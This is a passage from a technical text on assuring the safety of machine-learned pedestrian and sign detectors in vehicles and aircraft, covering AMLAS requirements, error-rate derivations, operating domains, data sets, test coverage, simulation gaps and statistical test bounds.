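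Developers can also revise the figures. Abbaspour and colleagues want developers to use tests to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target for the vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developers tighten the requirements and test again.

### Performance and robustness

AMLAS calls for two kinds of requirement on the model. Performance requirements cover how often, how early and how precisely the model must be right. Robustness requirements cover the variations under which it must stay right, such as changes in lighting or a person's pose.

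*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows a full set of both. SMIRK is an emergency brake for pedestrians on country roads that exists only in simulation. Its radar finds objects, and if one is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. For such objects, the performance requirements are:

- accuracy of 93% within 80 metres;
- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres;
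- false detections per image of at most 0.1% within 80 metres;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one image;
- a position within 50 cm of the true one;
- at least ten images processed per second.

The robustness requirements are that the network must work in all situations within the operational design domain and for pedestrians of any size, appearance and upright pose.

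The distances are consistent, since the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h. The 93% figure has a weaker basis. It comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. SMIRK's developers confirmed it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

The word "upright" also matters, because the AMLAS example covers a person in any pose, whereas SMIRK's developers did not design it for people sitting or lying on the road. Someone who knows only that the system brakes for pedestrians would probably not expect this limit.

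### Checking the requirements themselves

A measurable requirement can still be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues name expert review and simulation as the usual ways to check for such errors.

SMIRK's developers used a Fagan inspection, a formal review with fixed steps. Each reviewer read the requirements alone, from a perspective that suited their expertise. Everyone then met to go through the whole document, the authors revised it, and the reviewers confirmed that their points were resolved. The requirements on size and appearance came out of this review. The authors also used the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how much work remained. If reviewers working alone find mostly the same problems, few are probably left. But if they all share a false assumption, none of them will report it, and the estimate will be too low.

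To test the requirements in simulation, engineers build a system that barely meets them and check whether it is safe. This does not require a trained network. For the city car, a program could take the correct boxes around the simulated pedestrians, delete 10% of them and make the rest 10% too large. If the simulated car hits someone it had room to stop for, the requirements are too weak. But the result depends heavily on which boxes the program deletes.

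### Images and encounters

The car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before full braking and *a* the deceleration. With the earlier dry-road figures, this is about 19 metres at 50 km/h, so the braking software must confirm the pedestrian before the car is within that distance.

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the software needs one box in five images to confirm a pedestrian. Five images take up to half a second, in which the car travels another 7 metres. The detector therefore has to work from about 26 metres on a dry road, and on a wet road the distance rises from 27 metres to 34.

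Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing someone in all five images is 0.1⁵, or one encounter in 100,000. If the errors are fully correlated, so that the detector misses a given person either in all five images or in none, the chance is one encounter in ten, even though the score per image is the same.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Five images taken within half a second show the same person in the same coat against much the same background, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. If a detector never finds 1% of pedestrians and misses the others independently in about 9% of images, its average miss rate is still 10%, but it misses about one person in a hundred in all five images, a thousand times as many as it would if all its errors were independent.

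This is why a requirement on sequences, like SMIRK's, is useful. If errors were independent and occurred at the permitted miss rate of 7%, only about 96% of sequences would have at most one miss, so SMIRK's 99% requirement is stricter. It still doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1% of sequences, which could all involve the same kind of pedestrian.

Preventing needless braking conflicts with detecting people reliably. At SMIRK's limit of 0.1% false detections per image, a camera taking ten images a second would produce a false detection about every 100 seconds. This rate is acceptable in SMIRK because its network matters only when the radar reports an object on a collision course. The city car has no radar, so it would have to wait for several detections before braking, which makes it more likely to fail to detect someone.

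### From acceptable risk to an error rate

The acceptable rate at which the detector misses a whole encounter has to be derived from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers derive an acceptance criterion from a benchmark, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) mentions statistics from the target market and the criteria of comparable established systems as possible sources. The hardest step in the derivation is breaking this criterion down into an error rate for one component. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this has already been done, but according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, that assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions (Level 3).

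In an invented example, drivers overlook a pedestrian in their path once every million kilometres, and the manufacturer accepts one collision per 100 million kilometres in which the car had room to stop but did not. The braking function may then fail in one such encounter in 100. If the manufacturer allocates half of these failures to the detector and half to everything else, the detector may miss one encounter in 200. If the detector only has to box the pedestrian in one of five images, the permitted miss rate per image is about 35% when errors are independent and 0.5% when they are fully correlated.

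So the acceptable score differs by a factor of 70, depending on something the score does not measure. The other inputs are uncertain too. Nobody knows exactly how often drivers overlook pedestrians, and if they come to rely on the system and overlook twice as many, the detector must miss no more than half as large a share of encounters. Allotting half of the permitted failures to the detector was also a choice.

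### Burton's causal model and a worked calculation

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a failure comes about. A cause, such as too few training images of people in dark clothes, leaves the network with an insufficiency, in this case difficulty detecting such people. A triggering condition, such as dusk, turns the insufficiency into an error, here a missing bounding box. If the software after the network does not compensate, the car fails to brake. Engineers can intervene at any point along this path.

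Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract. Whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions *A*, the system's output must satisfy certain guarantees *G*. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so he replaces it with a condition on probabilities:

P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

Here *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantees. The team can't calculate the left side exactly because it never knows how often every input occurs on real streets. It can measure the share of test inputs on which the system fails, but this counts each input equally. If dusk makes up a tenth of real driving but only a hundredth of the test, the measured failure rate will largely leave out the system's problems with dark coats.

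The developers therefore need evidence beyond the failure rate. Burton adds targeted tests of the model, such as tests of how its errors are distributed, and measurements of how many errors other parts catch during operation. If the evidence still falls short, the developers change the design or the training data. They set a target for each property, and if all the targets are met, they infer that the system meets the acceptance criterion. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants to minimise it.

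The model helps with the breakdown because it ties the network's targets to the processing that follows it. If a filter removes most isolated false boxes, the developers can tolerate more of them and tune the network to miss fewer people. There may be no good remedy for a missed pedestrian during operation, so design and training have to do more to prevent one. Burton's example of an acceptance criterion refers to detection within any sequence of *N* images, which avoids the mistake of scoring images one by one. But he gives no values for *N*, the critical distance or the required detection rate, and no procedure for setting them.

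Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, reviews later work by Burton and two colleagues that takes account of uncertainty in the measurements, and finds that it still does not explain how to derive the target values. Pai then derives some for an aircraft system that detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft is taxiing and warns the pilot. The calculation runs as follows:

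1. The safety assessment rates a faulty warning as minor, because the pilot is the main safeguard, and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which shows how failures of parts combine, leads to a limit for the sign detector of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation.
2. The aircraft's speed and braking and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images of a sign.
3. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so seven misses mean failure.
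4. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image and the errors are independent, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ for *i* from 7 to 12. This reaches 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1.

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough for a system that is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000. Pai admits that successive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on real sequences.

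This defence works only if the testers check the limit for whole encounters as well as the limit per image. If errors were fully correlated, the network could meet the limit of 0.1 per image and still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. The testers would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a miss to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.0002. Pai calculates that measuring the error rate per image closely enough takes at least 26,393 independent samples, and 12 images from one approach would not count as 12 independent samples. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

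### Purposes that resist specification

Some purposes are hard to turn into numbers. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or hidden the person may be, and how many errors in a row are tolerable. A team can settle these points by decision, but "drive considerately" is harder to specify because what is considerate changes with the situation and people disagree about it. ISO 21448 requires developers to identify insufficiencies in the behaviour they specify but, as Salem and colleagues note, does not tell them how to specify it.

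They distinguish norm behaviour, the legal, social and ethical expectations of a vehicle in general, from target behaviour, which is what the vehicle must do in a particular scenario. Norm behaviour may be vague or contradictory, so developers resolve the conflicts scenario by scenario and record their reasons.

The work starts with sources such as the German traffic code, legal commentaries and court cases. The analysts work through each scenario as a lawyer would a case. They pose a question, set out the conditions under which a rule applies, check whether the scenario meets them, and state the result. They then enter this analysis in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can reason with, and add rules that lead from facts about a scene to the manoeuvres open to the car. Software checks the ontology and rules for contradictions, but experts still have to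 judge whether they are right, since a consistent specification can be wrong.

At a pedestrian crossing, for example, the car's behaviour depends on whether someone intends to cross, which is ambiguous. A team might decide that anyone who stands within a metre of the kerb and faces the road intends to cross. The car would stop for a man waiting for a friend but not for a child running up from a garden. The rule is poor, but it is recorded beside the law it interprets, so a lawyer or safety engineer can object before the car goes on sale. Salem and colleagues criticise attempts to translate traffic rules straight into logic because such decisions are then hard to see in the formulas.

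The paper demonstrates its method on only two scenarios under German law and does not claim that the method guarantees legal compliance. A detector would still have to recognise that a person is facing the road.

### One network from camera to controls

Stage 1 of AMLAS depends on a defined architecture, because engineers have to work out how a component's output could contribute to a hazard, given the parts around it. Suppose the city car's successor has a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. The car has no separate detector that engineers could require to find a pedestrian at 27 metres. Nearly all the safety requirements on the car's driving then apply to that one network, so stage 1 can do little to divide them among components.

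In stage 2, the engineers would have to write requirements on driving behaviour, for instance that the car must stop at least a metre short of the pedestrian in a given percentage of encounters. One advantage is that testers could count encounters directly instead of converting from images. But labelled photographs would no longer be enough, and testers would need a simulator or a test track where the car's actions change what the camera records next. If the car hit a pedestrian, they could not easily tell whether the network had failed to detect the person or misjudged the distance. The limit of one failure in 100 encounters from the earlier calculation would still apply to the whole function, but perception would have no separate limit to test against.

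Developers could train the network to output pedestrian boxes as well and set requirements on those, but a correct box would not prove that the braking command depends on it. Behaviour specifications like those Salem and colleagues propose are easier to apply to such a network, because they describe what the car should do without assuming a particular technical solution.

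## Context: operating conditions, scenarios and data

The requirement to find every pedestrian at 27 metres means little without stated conditions, because the city car's detector might meet it on a dry afternoon and fail on a wet night. Engineers choose a finite set of conditions to design for, turn them into situations they can test, and collect images to represent them. If they leave out a condition along the way, the network won't be trained or tested on it.

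### The operational design domain

So far the city car's ODD is a single sentence about streets, speed, light and weather, which leaves a lot open. Is a car park a city street? Does "rain" include a cloudburst? ISO (2023) published a common vocabulary for such questions as ISO 34503, a taxonomy in which broad conditions branch into more specific ones. It has three main branches:

- Scenery covers whatever stays in its place, such as lanes, signs, road surfaces, junctions and roadworks. Traffic lights belong here too, even though they change.
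- Environmental conditions are temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates such as fog, illumination and radio connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The standard mainly addresses vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, but its vocabulary also suits the city car. Under the standard, boundaries should be objective, so "rain" would become a maximum rainfall in millimetres per hour. The standard does not cover how a vehicle should monitor these conditions while driving.

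ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions in which people will use the vehicle. If the manufacturer sells the city car in Oslo, the car's target domain includes snow. The standard is slightly inconsistent about which is usually larger, but it states that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain. An automated vehicle therefore needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. The city car instead relies on its driver, who has to know that automatic braking is not designed for snow.

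*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of treating conditions that an ODD does not mention. Restrictive definitions include only what they list, while permissive ones include everything they do not exclude. Suppose the city car's ODD does not mention electric scooters. Under a permissive definition, the detector has to cope with them. Under a restrictive one, the car is outside its ODD whenever a scooter appears, which formally frees the developers from handling scooters but does not protect the rider.

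Skoglund and colleagues turn part of the ISO taxonomy into a template that software can check. In their example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the software rejects any other value. Engineers must state whether traffic drives on the left or the right, but if they enter no lane width, the software uses a default of 2.7 metres. Defaults save work and prevent typing errors. They can also put an assumption into the ODD that nobody on the team consciously made, so a reviewer should probably check the defaults first.

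Manufacturers and test laboratories also need to exchange these descriptions. ASAM (2025), an association that standardises simulation and measurement formats, released version 1.0.0 of its exchange format OpenODD in April 2025. A shared format helps two companies mean the same thing by "moderate rain", but it doesn't show whether their detector works in those conditions.

### From conditions to scenarios

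An ODD lists conditions, and a scenario adds what happens in them. One common way to describe a scenario is in layers, so that engineers can change one layer and keep the others. The German research project PEGASUS used six:

| Layer | Example for the city car |
|---|---|
| Road | A straight street with two lanes |
| Roadside infrastructure | A sign for a pedestrian crossing |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks that narrow one lane |
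| Movable objects | A parked van and a woman who steps out from behind it |
| Environment | Rain, street lighting |
| Digital information | None, because this car has no radio link |

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) starts from these layers and lists 21 driving behaviours for highways, cities and hubs. It then combines the ODD's parameters with the requirements for each behaviour to produce families of test scenarios.

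Scenarios also differ in how much they specify. ISO names four levels: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is written in ordinary words, such as "A woman steps out from behind a van on a rainy night". An abstract scenario describes the same events in a form software can read. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h, and a concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 43 km/h with the woman 31 metres away. Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests, and one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones.

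The standard calls for developers to check how much of the ODD their scenarios cover. It also calls for tests outside the ODD, because people will take the vehicle there. For the city car, that means at least a few tests in snow.

### Triggering conditions

Some conditions inside the ODD are much harder for a learned component than others. In the earlier example of the dark coat, the triggering condition was dusk, which is well within the city car's ODD. The ODD does not mention coats.

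Engineers can look for such conditions by working backwards from a hazard. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car with a learned object detector. They first draw a graph of the abilities the car needs and the conditions each one depends on. For example, detecting an obstacle depends on the weather, the illumination and the angle of the sun. They then take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, and trace the events that lead to it. They link poor detection to rain, fog, light and speed, and late braking to a wet or snow-covered surface. They divide each condition into numerical classes. Rain is heavy from 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the worst class of fog means visibility below 60 metres.

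Simulation results can also refine the boundaries of the ODD. In one example, a decision tree, which learns yes-or-no rules from examples, works out the conditions in which a car stays safe while parking. The rules show how much the performance of a system with a learned detector depends on its surroundings, but they apply to the whole car and give no miss rate for the detector. They also need checking, because two of the published rules conflict. One places speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD when the sun is above a certain angle. The other places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it, for the same sun, lighting and visibility, if rain stays below 1.84 centimetres per hour. A car doing 60 km/h in those conditions in dry weather would be both inside and outside its ODD.

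Once a team has found a triggering condition, it can improve the component, add another safeguard or remove the condition from the ODD. Removal requires no development work, but if the city car's manufacturer excluded rainy nights, people would still step off the kerb then, and the driver would have to notice them without help.

### How the context gets into the network

A network learns about rain only from its training data, whereas a hand-written program can contain a rule about it. Choosing the data for a network therefore also means choosing the context. In stage 3 of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues ask for written requirements on four qualities of the data.

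**Relevance** is how closely the data match the intended use. Images for a car should be taken from roughly where its camera will be mounted, which rules out aerial views. For the city car, they should probably be taken through the same kind of windscreen.

**Completeness** means that the data cover the ways the context varies. For example, a requirement might be to include images taken at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on country roads and under urban street lighting.

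**Accuracy** mostly concerns the labels. If the detector must place a pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, the people who label the images need to know which part of the body to mark. One suggested rule is to mark the point closest to the roadway. Labels can have a large effect on the results. In a medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers had three eye specialists settle their disagreements about the label instead of taking a majority vote.

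**Balance** is how the examples in a dataset are distributed. A widely praised model for predicting acute kidney failure was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men, although doctors would use it for women too.

Balanced data may not represent real operating conditions. Developers may want half the training images to show rainy nights so that the network learns to cope with them. But if they measured the miss rate on the same mixture, the result would be the rate for a vehicle that does half its driving on rainy nights.

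Some data are impossible to collect, such as footage of young children running in front of fast cars. Developers can instead alter existing images, for example by simulating different lighting on the same object, use a simulator, or borrow data from a similar vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues want a log of all these decisions and the reasons for them. If the team assumes that images from a test car with different suspension are good enough, the log should include that assumption so that others can challenge it.

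### Three separate data sets

AMLAS requires three sets of data. Developers train and tune the model on the development data, then check it themselves on the internal test data. The model is tested on the verification data, which the developers have not seen, only after they consider it ready for release.

The verification team keeps its data from the developers because a network can learn individual examples. Suppose the team finds that the city car's detector misses a woman with a red umbrella and sends the image to the developers. They add it to the training data, and the detector now finds her. It may still miss other people with umbrellas, but testing it on the same image can no longer reveal this.

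The data sets also must not share nearly identical images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces long runs of them, and if the team splits these at random, the verification set will contain images almost the same as those used in training. Assigning each drive, or even each city, to a single set is safer.

Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to try to make the model fail. Difficult conditions rarely coincide in ordinary recordings, so the team should deliberately look for combinations of them. Their example combines fog, rain, ice, high-beam headlights and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. A test set built this way is useful for finding weaknesses, but its overall miss rate is not an estimate of the miss rate on the road.

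### Counting combinations

To check completeness, a team can divide each factor into a few values and look for combinations that have no images. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. Combining these with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They concede that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and ask for an explanation of why the missing ones are not a problem.

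Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At ten images per combination, the city car's manufacturer would need almost 98 million labelled images, many of them showing situations that rarely occur.

Pairwise coverage needs far fewer tests than covering every combination of all the factors. It requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of each other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in total. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so 50 well-chosen tests are enough.

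The smaller set of tests can miss combinations of three values. For example, it may pair rain with night, night with a dark coat, and rain with a dark coat in separate tests, but never include all three in the same test. The ten factors have 15,000 possible combinations of three values, and 50 tests can cover at most 6,000 of them. At least 60% therefore remain untested, possibly including dangerous ones.

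A test set can cover a combination of operating conditions without showing that the detector handles it well. In an evenly constructed set of 50 tests, rain and night appear together in two. A pedestrian detector that misses 5% of pedestrians on rainy nights will still pass both tests about 90% of the time.

Risk-weighted coverage gives each combination of operating conditions a weight based on how often it occurs and how severe the outcome could be. The team reports the share of the total weight that its tests cover. This favours testing the higher-risk combinations, which is usually a better use of a limited budget. However, the weights depend on what the team already believes, so a combination that nobody worries about gets a low weight, and the team can report 95% coverage without ever testing it.

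Neither kind of coverage accounts for factors missing from the list. If clothing is not one of the ten factors, tests could cover all 9.8 million combinations using only people in light-coloured jackets.

### The same detector with two miss rates

Even a detector that never changes can have very different miss rates, depending on the mix of conditions. Suppose the city car's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 5% on rainy nights. In the test set, 1% of the pedestrians appear on rainy nights. The test reports

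0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%.

In the cities where the manufacturer sells the car, 10% of the encounters happen on rainy nights. The miss rate in operation is then

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%.

On the road, the detector misses pedestrians about four times as often as in the test. The earlier calculation for the city car set a limit of one missed encounter in 200, or 0.5%. The detector stays comfortably within that limit in the test but exceeds it on the road. Every label may be correct, and the test set contains rainy nights, so a simple check for completeness would find nothing wrong.

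A test set ten times as large, collected in the same way, would give the same 0.15% with more confidence. More data reduce the random error (a later section covers statistical bounds) but do not correct the wrong mix.

The team could correct this by measuring the two miss rates separately and weighting them by how often each condition occurs in operation. This requires knowing those frequencies, as well as the weather and time of day for every image. The team also needs enough images from rainy nights. Among 10,000 test pedestrians, only 100 would appear on rainy nights, so the crucial 5% miss rate would be based on about five misses.

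### Why volume does not make data representative

Now suppose the team has corrected the share of rainy nights, but the detector performs worse on people in dark coats. On rainy nights it misses 21% of them and 1% of everyone else. In the rainy test images, one in five people wears a dark coat, so the average miss rate is 5%, as before. But the detector is operating in winter, when half the people out on rainy nights wear dark coats. The miss rate on those nights rises to 11%, and the overall rate rises to 1.19%, twice what the team predicted after its correction.

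The team could also correct for coats if it knew that coats mattered, but other properties, such as umbrellas or reflections from wet asphalt, might matter too. Collecting more images does not resolve what Poddey and colleagues call the representativeness challenge, because the team would still lack a list of the properties that matter.

The right list of operating conditions depends on the sensor and the task. The colour of a coat, for example, matters to a camera but not to a radar. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which a perception system finds a similar amount of free space ahead. The first is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. In the second, a school bus is waiting on the left, there is a school on the right, and classes have just finished. The scenes are much alike for a component that only measures free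 space, but a component that chooses the speed needs to recognise that children may run out from between parked cars. Even whether it is a school day could matter. The same collection of images might therefore be adequate for the first component but badly incomplete for the second.

Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example with JAAD, a public data set of pedestrians. It has extensive labels and many different poses, but only a limited range of crossings. This limitation might not affect a detector that has learned to recognise human bodies, but it would greatly affect the network described earlier, which relies on the white stripes. The developers do not know which of the two they have.

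The team has to study the component's errors to learn which properties matter, and then go back to the data. The team will discover some properties only after release, which is one reason to detect unfamiliar inputs during operation.

### Simulation and the reality gap

A simulator can produce thousands of rainy nights and test collisions without hurting anyone. But a simulated street is another model of the context, and the difference between it and a real street is called the reality gap. For example, if simulated wet asphalt reflects less light than real asphalt, the detector may detect every pedestrian in simulation but miss some on real roads.

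*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. It describes two ways the gap can mislead testers. If a simulator is too benign, a vehicle can pass its tests and then fail in reality, which gives testers false confidence. A simulator that is too harsh produces false alarms, which lead engineers to look for defects that don't exist.

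Researchers measure the gap in several ways, and many studies combine them. In 132 of the studies, they compare simulated and real results directly, for example by recreating a real drive. In 130, they compare how well the driving system or one of its parts performs its task. Reway and colleagues, for instance, ran a camera-based object detector on simulated and real footage and compared its performance, which is close to what the city car's team would need. In 65 studies, researchers compare statistical distributions, such as the speeds of simulated and real traffic, and in 24 they compare image quality or features. Sixteen studies contain no substantive evaluation.

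About three quarters of the studies (179) try to reduce the gap. The most common approach, used in 56, is to put real equipment into the simulation, such as a real car that reacts to virtual traffic. Forty-one studies use generative models to make images or scenes more realistic. Others model the behaviour of traffic, reconstruct scenes from recorded drives and accident reports, or calculate in more detail how a sensor responds to rain or distance.

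It is less clear how much this helps someone who has to approve a car. A more realistic image may not change the detector's output, while a small timing error can determine whether the car brakes soon enough. To know whether a discrepancy matters, researchers would have to trace it from the sensor through the car's behaviour to the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measurements into four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use more than one group and only three use all four, and even those do not necessarily establish that one discrepancy causes another. The review therefore calls for researchers to run matching simulated and real tests and record how often the two disagree on pass or fail.

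A team can make part of this comparison with recordings, by running the city car's detector on a recorded rainy night and on a simulated copy of it, then comparing the bounding boxes. But a recording cannot show what the camera would have seen if the braking software had slowed the car earlier, so recordings alone are not enough to support claims about braking.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn against treating coverage of the ODD as an estimate of performance. A performance estimate needs to account for how often each situation occurs, how the team selected its tests, how far the tests depend on one another, and how much of the reality gap remains. For example, running a million simulated encounters with the same faulty model of wet asphalt does not reduce the error that the model introduces.

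## Realisation: training and verifying the model

Once the city car's team has its requirements and images, it can train a detector and check whether the detector is good enough. AMLAS covers the training in stage 4 and the checking in stage 5.

### The model development log

Developers usually train several networks with different architectures and hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or the length of training) and keep the one that performs best. Hawkins and colleagues ask them to write down each important choice, with the reason for it, in a model development log. An entry for the city car might record that the developers lowered the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 because the detector then missed fewer people, while false boxes on the internal test data stayed within the limit.

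The log matters because nobody can work out these reasons from the finished weights. It also helps when a model does badly in a test, because it is often unclear what to change in the network. In one example from the AMLAS guidance, a model does worse than expected on new images, and the developers notice that it fails more often in bright sunlight. They may then have to go back to stage 3 and collect more images taken in bright sunlight.

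A model often does badly on new data because of overfitting, which means that it has fitted accidental features of its training data. For example, if most of the dangerous scenes in a dataset come from a simulator, the model may rely on sensor noise in the real images and rendering flaws in the simulated ones instead of learning what makes a scene dangerous. Developers can reduce overfitting by stopping training once it brings no more improvement, or by penalising large networks to favour simpler ones. They should record both decisions in the log.

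Several candidate models may pass the internal tests. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five models that sort objects into ten classes. All five reach the minimum accuracy for every class, but each is the most accurate on a different class. The city car's team could face a similar choice between a detector that is better with children and one that is better at night. The team has no formula for making this choice, and the best detector for a city may not be the best one for country roads.

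### Handing the model over

The developers now freeze the weights and give the model to other people to verify. In stage 5, these verifiers check it against every safety requirement at least once. How independent they need to be depends on how critical the model is. For a critical one, they may have to belong to another team or even another organisation. They keep their own log of the reason for each test and how they kept their data from the developers.

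### Counting encounters without a miss

In the simplest check, testers show the detector many pedestrians and count the misses. If it misses none, they need to work out how high its true miss rate could still be.

Suppose the detector misses a share *p* of all encounters, and the testers try *n* independent ones. The chance that it misses nobody is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean test, the testers can rule out every *p* for which such a result had less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

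(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Thus 30,000 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 0.0001 at 95% confidence. This means that a detector with a higher miss rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20, not that the detector has a 95% chance of being that good.

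The limit for the city car was one missed encounter in 200, so about 600 encounters without a miss are enough to support the claim that the detector meets it. If the detector misses one person, the testers need about 950 encounters in total to support the same claim. They should probably plan for 950, because even a detector with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of completing 600 encounters without a miss.

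Testing the whole car on the road would take far longer. To show directly that it meets the manufacturer's limit of one avoidable collision per 100 million kilometres, test drivers would have to cover 300 million kilometres without one.

The derivation multiplies the chances for separate encounters, which is valid only if the encounters are independent. Video frames are not independent. If testers film 1,000 three-second encounters at ten images a second, and the detector makes no mistake in any of the 30,000 images, counting each image as a trial gives a bound of 0.0001. But if the detector always finds a given person in all 30 images or in none, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.003.

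For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction. If each encounter has *m* images and the errors within an encounter have correlation ρ, *N* images are equivalent to about *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 images are equivalent to about 1,900. Encounters filmed on the same drive also share the weather and the dirt on the windscreen, so they are not fully independent either.

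Reusing a test set also weakens the bound. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit ten such detectors one after another, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The testers can correct for this by dividing the 5% by ten, which changes the bound from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*. They would then need 53,000 encounters instead of 30,000 for the same claim. This correction works only if the developers learn only whether each detector passed. Otherwise, the testers need new encounters.

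The bound also holds only for the mix of encounters in the test, which may differ from the mix on the road.

### Disturbed inputs

To test robustness, testers take images the detector handles well, disturb them in steps, and measure how the miss rate rises. Hawkins and colleagues suggest blurring parts of an image as dirt on the lens would. Plotting the miss rate against blur shows how dirty the lens can get before the detector exceeds its miss-rate limit. Such a plot is useful only if the strength of the disturbance corresponds to something people can observe in the real car.

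*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly a network's performance can fall as images become noisier. The network estimates a toy car's position from an image of a track 1.8 units long. In one set of images, the car stays in the same place while the noise increases, and the error rises from 0.01 without noise to 0.25, 0.46 and finally 0.58, almost a third of the track's length.

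The test covers only the disturbances and strengths that testers chose. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Testers try evenly spaced values, and the model is safe at all but three isolated points. More tests around those points can show where the model becomes unsafe, but a slightly coarser grid might have missed all three.

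### Searching for failures

In search-based testing, an optimisation program chooses each test based on the results of earlier ones, rather than trying values at fixed steps. For the city car, the program could vary the speed, the rain, the lighting and the moment the woman steps out from behind the van. After each simulated run, it records the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, then tries values likely to make the gap smaller.

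The search for images that make a network fail can use the same mathematics as training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, while projected gradient descent keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of a single image to increase it. Every change stays within a set limit, but networks can fail even on changes too small for a person to notice.

A successful search produces a concrete failure that the developers can study. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the program deliberately looked for bad cases. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that there are no failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of problems called SoundnessBench, some of which contain failures that its designers hid from projected gradient descent.

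### Neuron coverage

Testers need a way to judge whether they have searched enough. Code coverage means little for a neural network, so researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. Hawkins and colleagues list two tools based on this idea, DeepXplore and DeepTest, among their examples of verification evidence. They concede that neuron coverage is not strictly analogous to code coverage, but see a use for it in finding inputs that are unusual compared with the training data.

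A tiny invented network shows why a high figure proves little. Its input *x* is the change in an image's brightness, positive for brighter and negative for darker. One neuron outputs max(0, *x*) and the other outputs max(0, −*x*). The network reports a pedestrian if its score is above zero, where

score = 1.5 − max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

Two tests, at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, activate both neurons, so coverage is 100%. The network passes both tests with a score of 1. At *x* = 2, however, the score is −0.5 and the network misses the pedestrian. Testers guided by coverage would have no reason to try that value, because coverage is already complete.

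Large networks have the same problem, because a neuron can be active for both correct and incorrect answers. Burton notes that measures such as neuron coverage do not necessarily capture the properties that lead to errors, and treats them as a supplement to other evidence. Neuron coverage seems reasonable for finding new test images, but a team should not offer it as evidence that the detector is safe.

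### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification can rule out failures that a search might miss. The verifier is a program that takes a network and a precisely stated property. It returns a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

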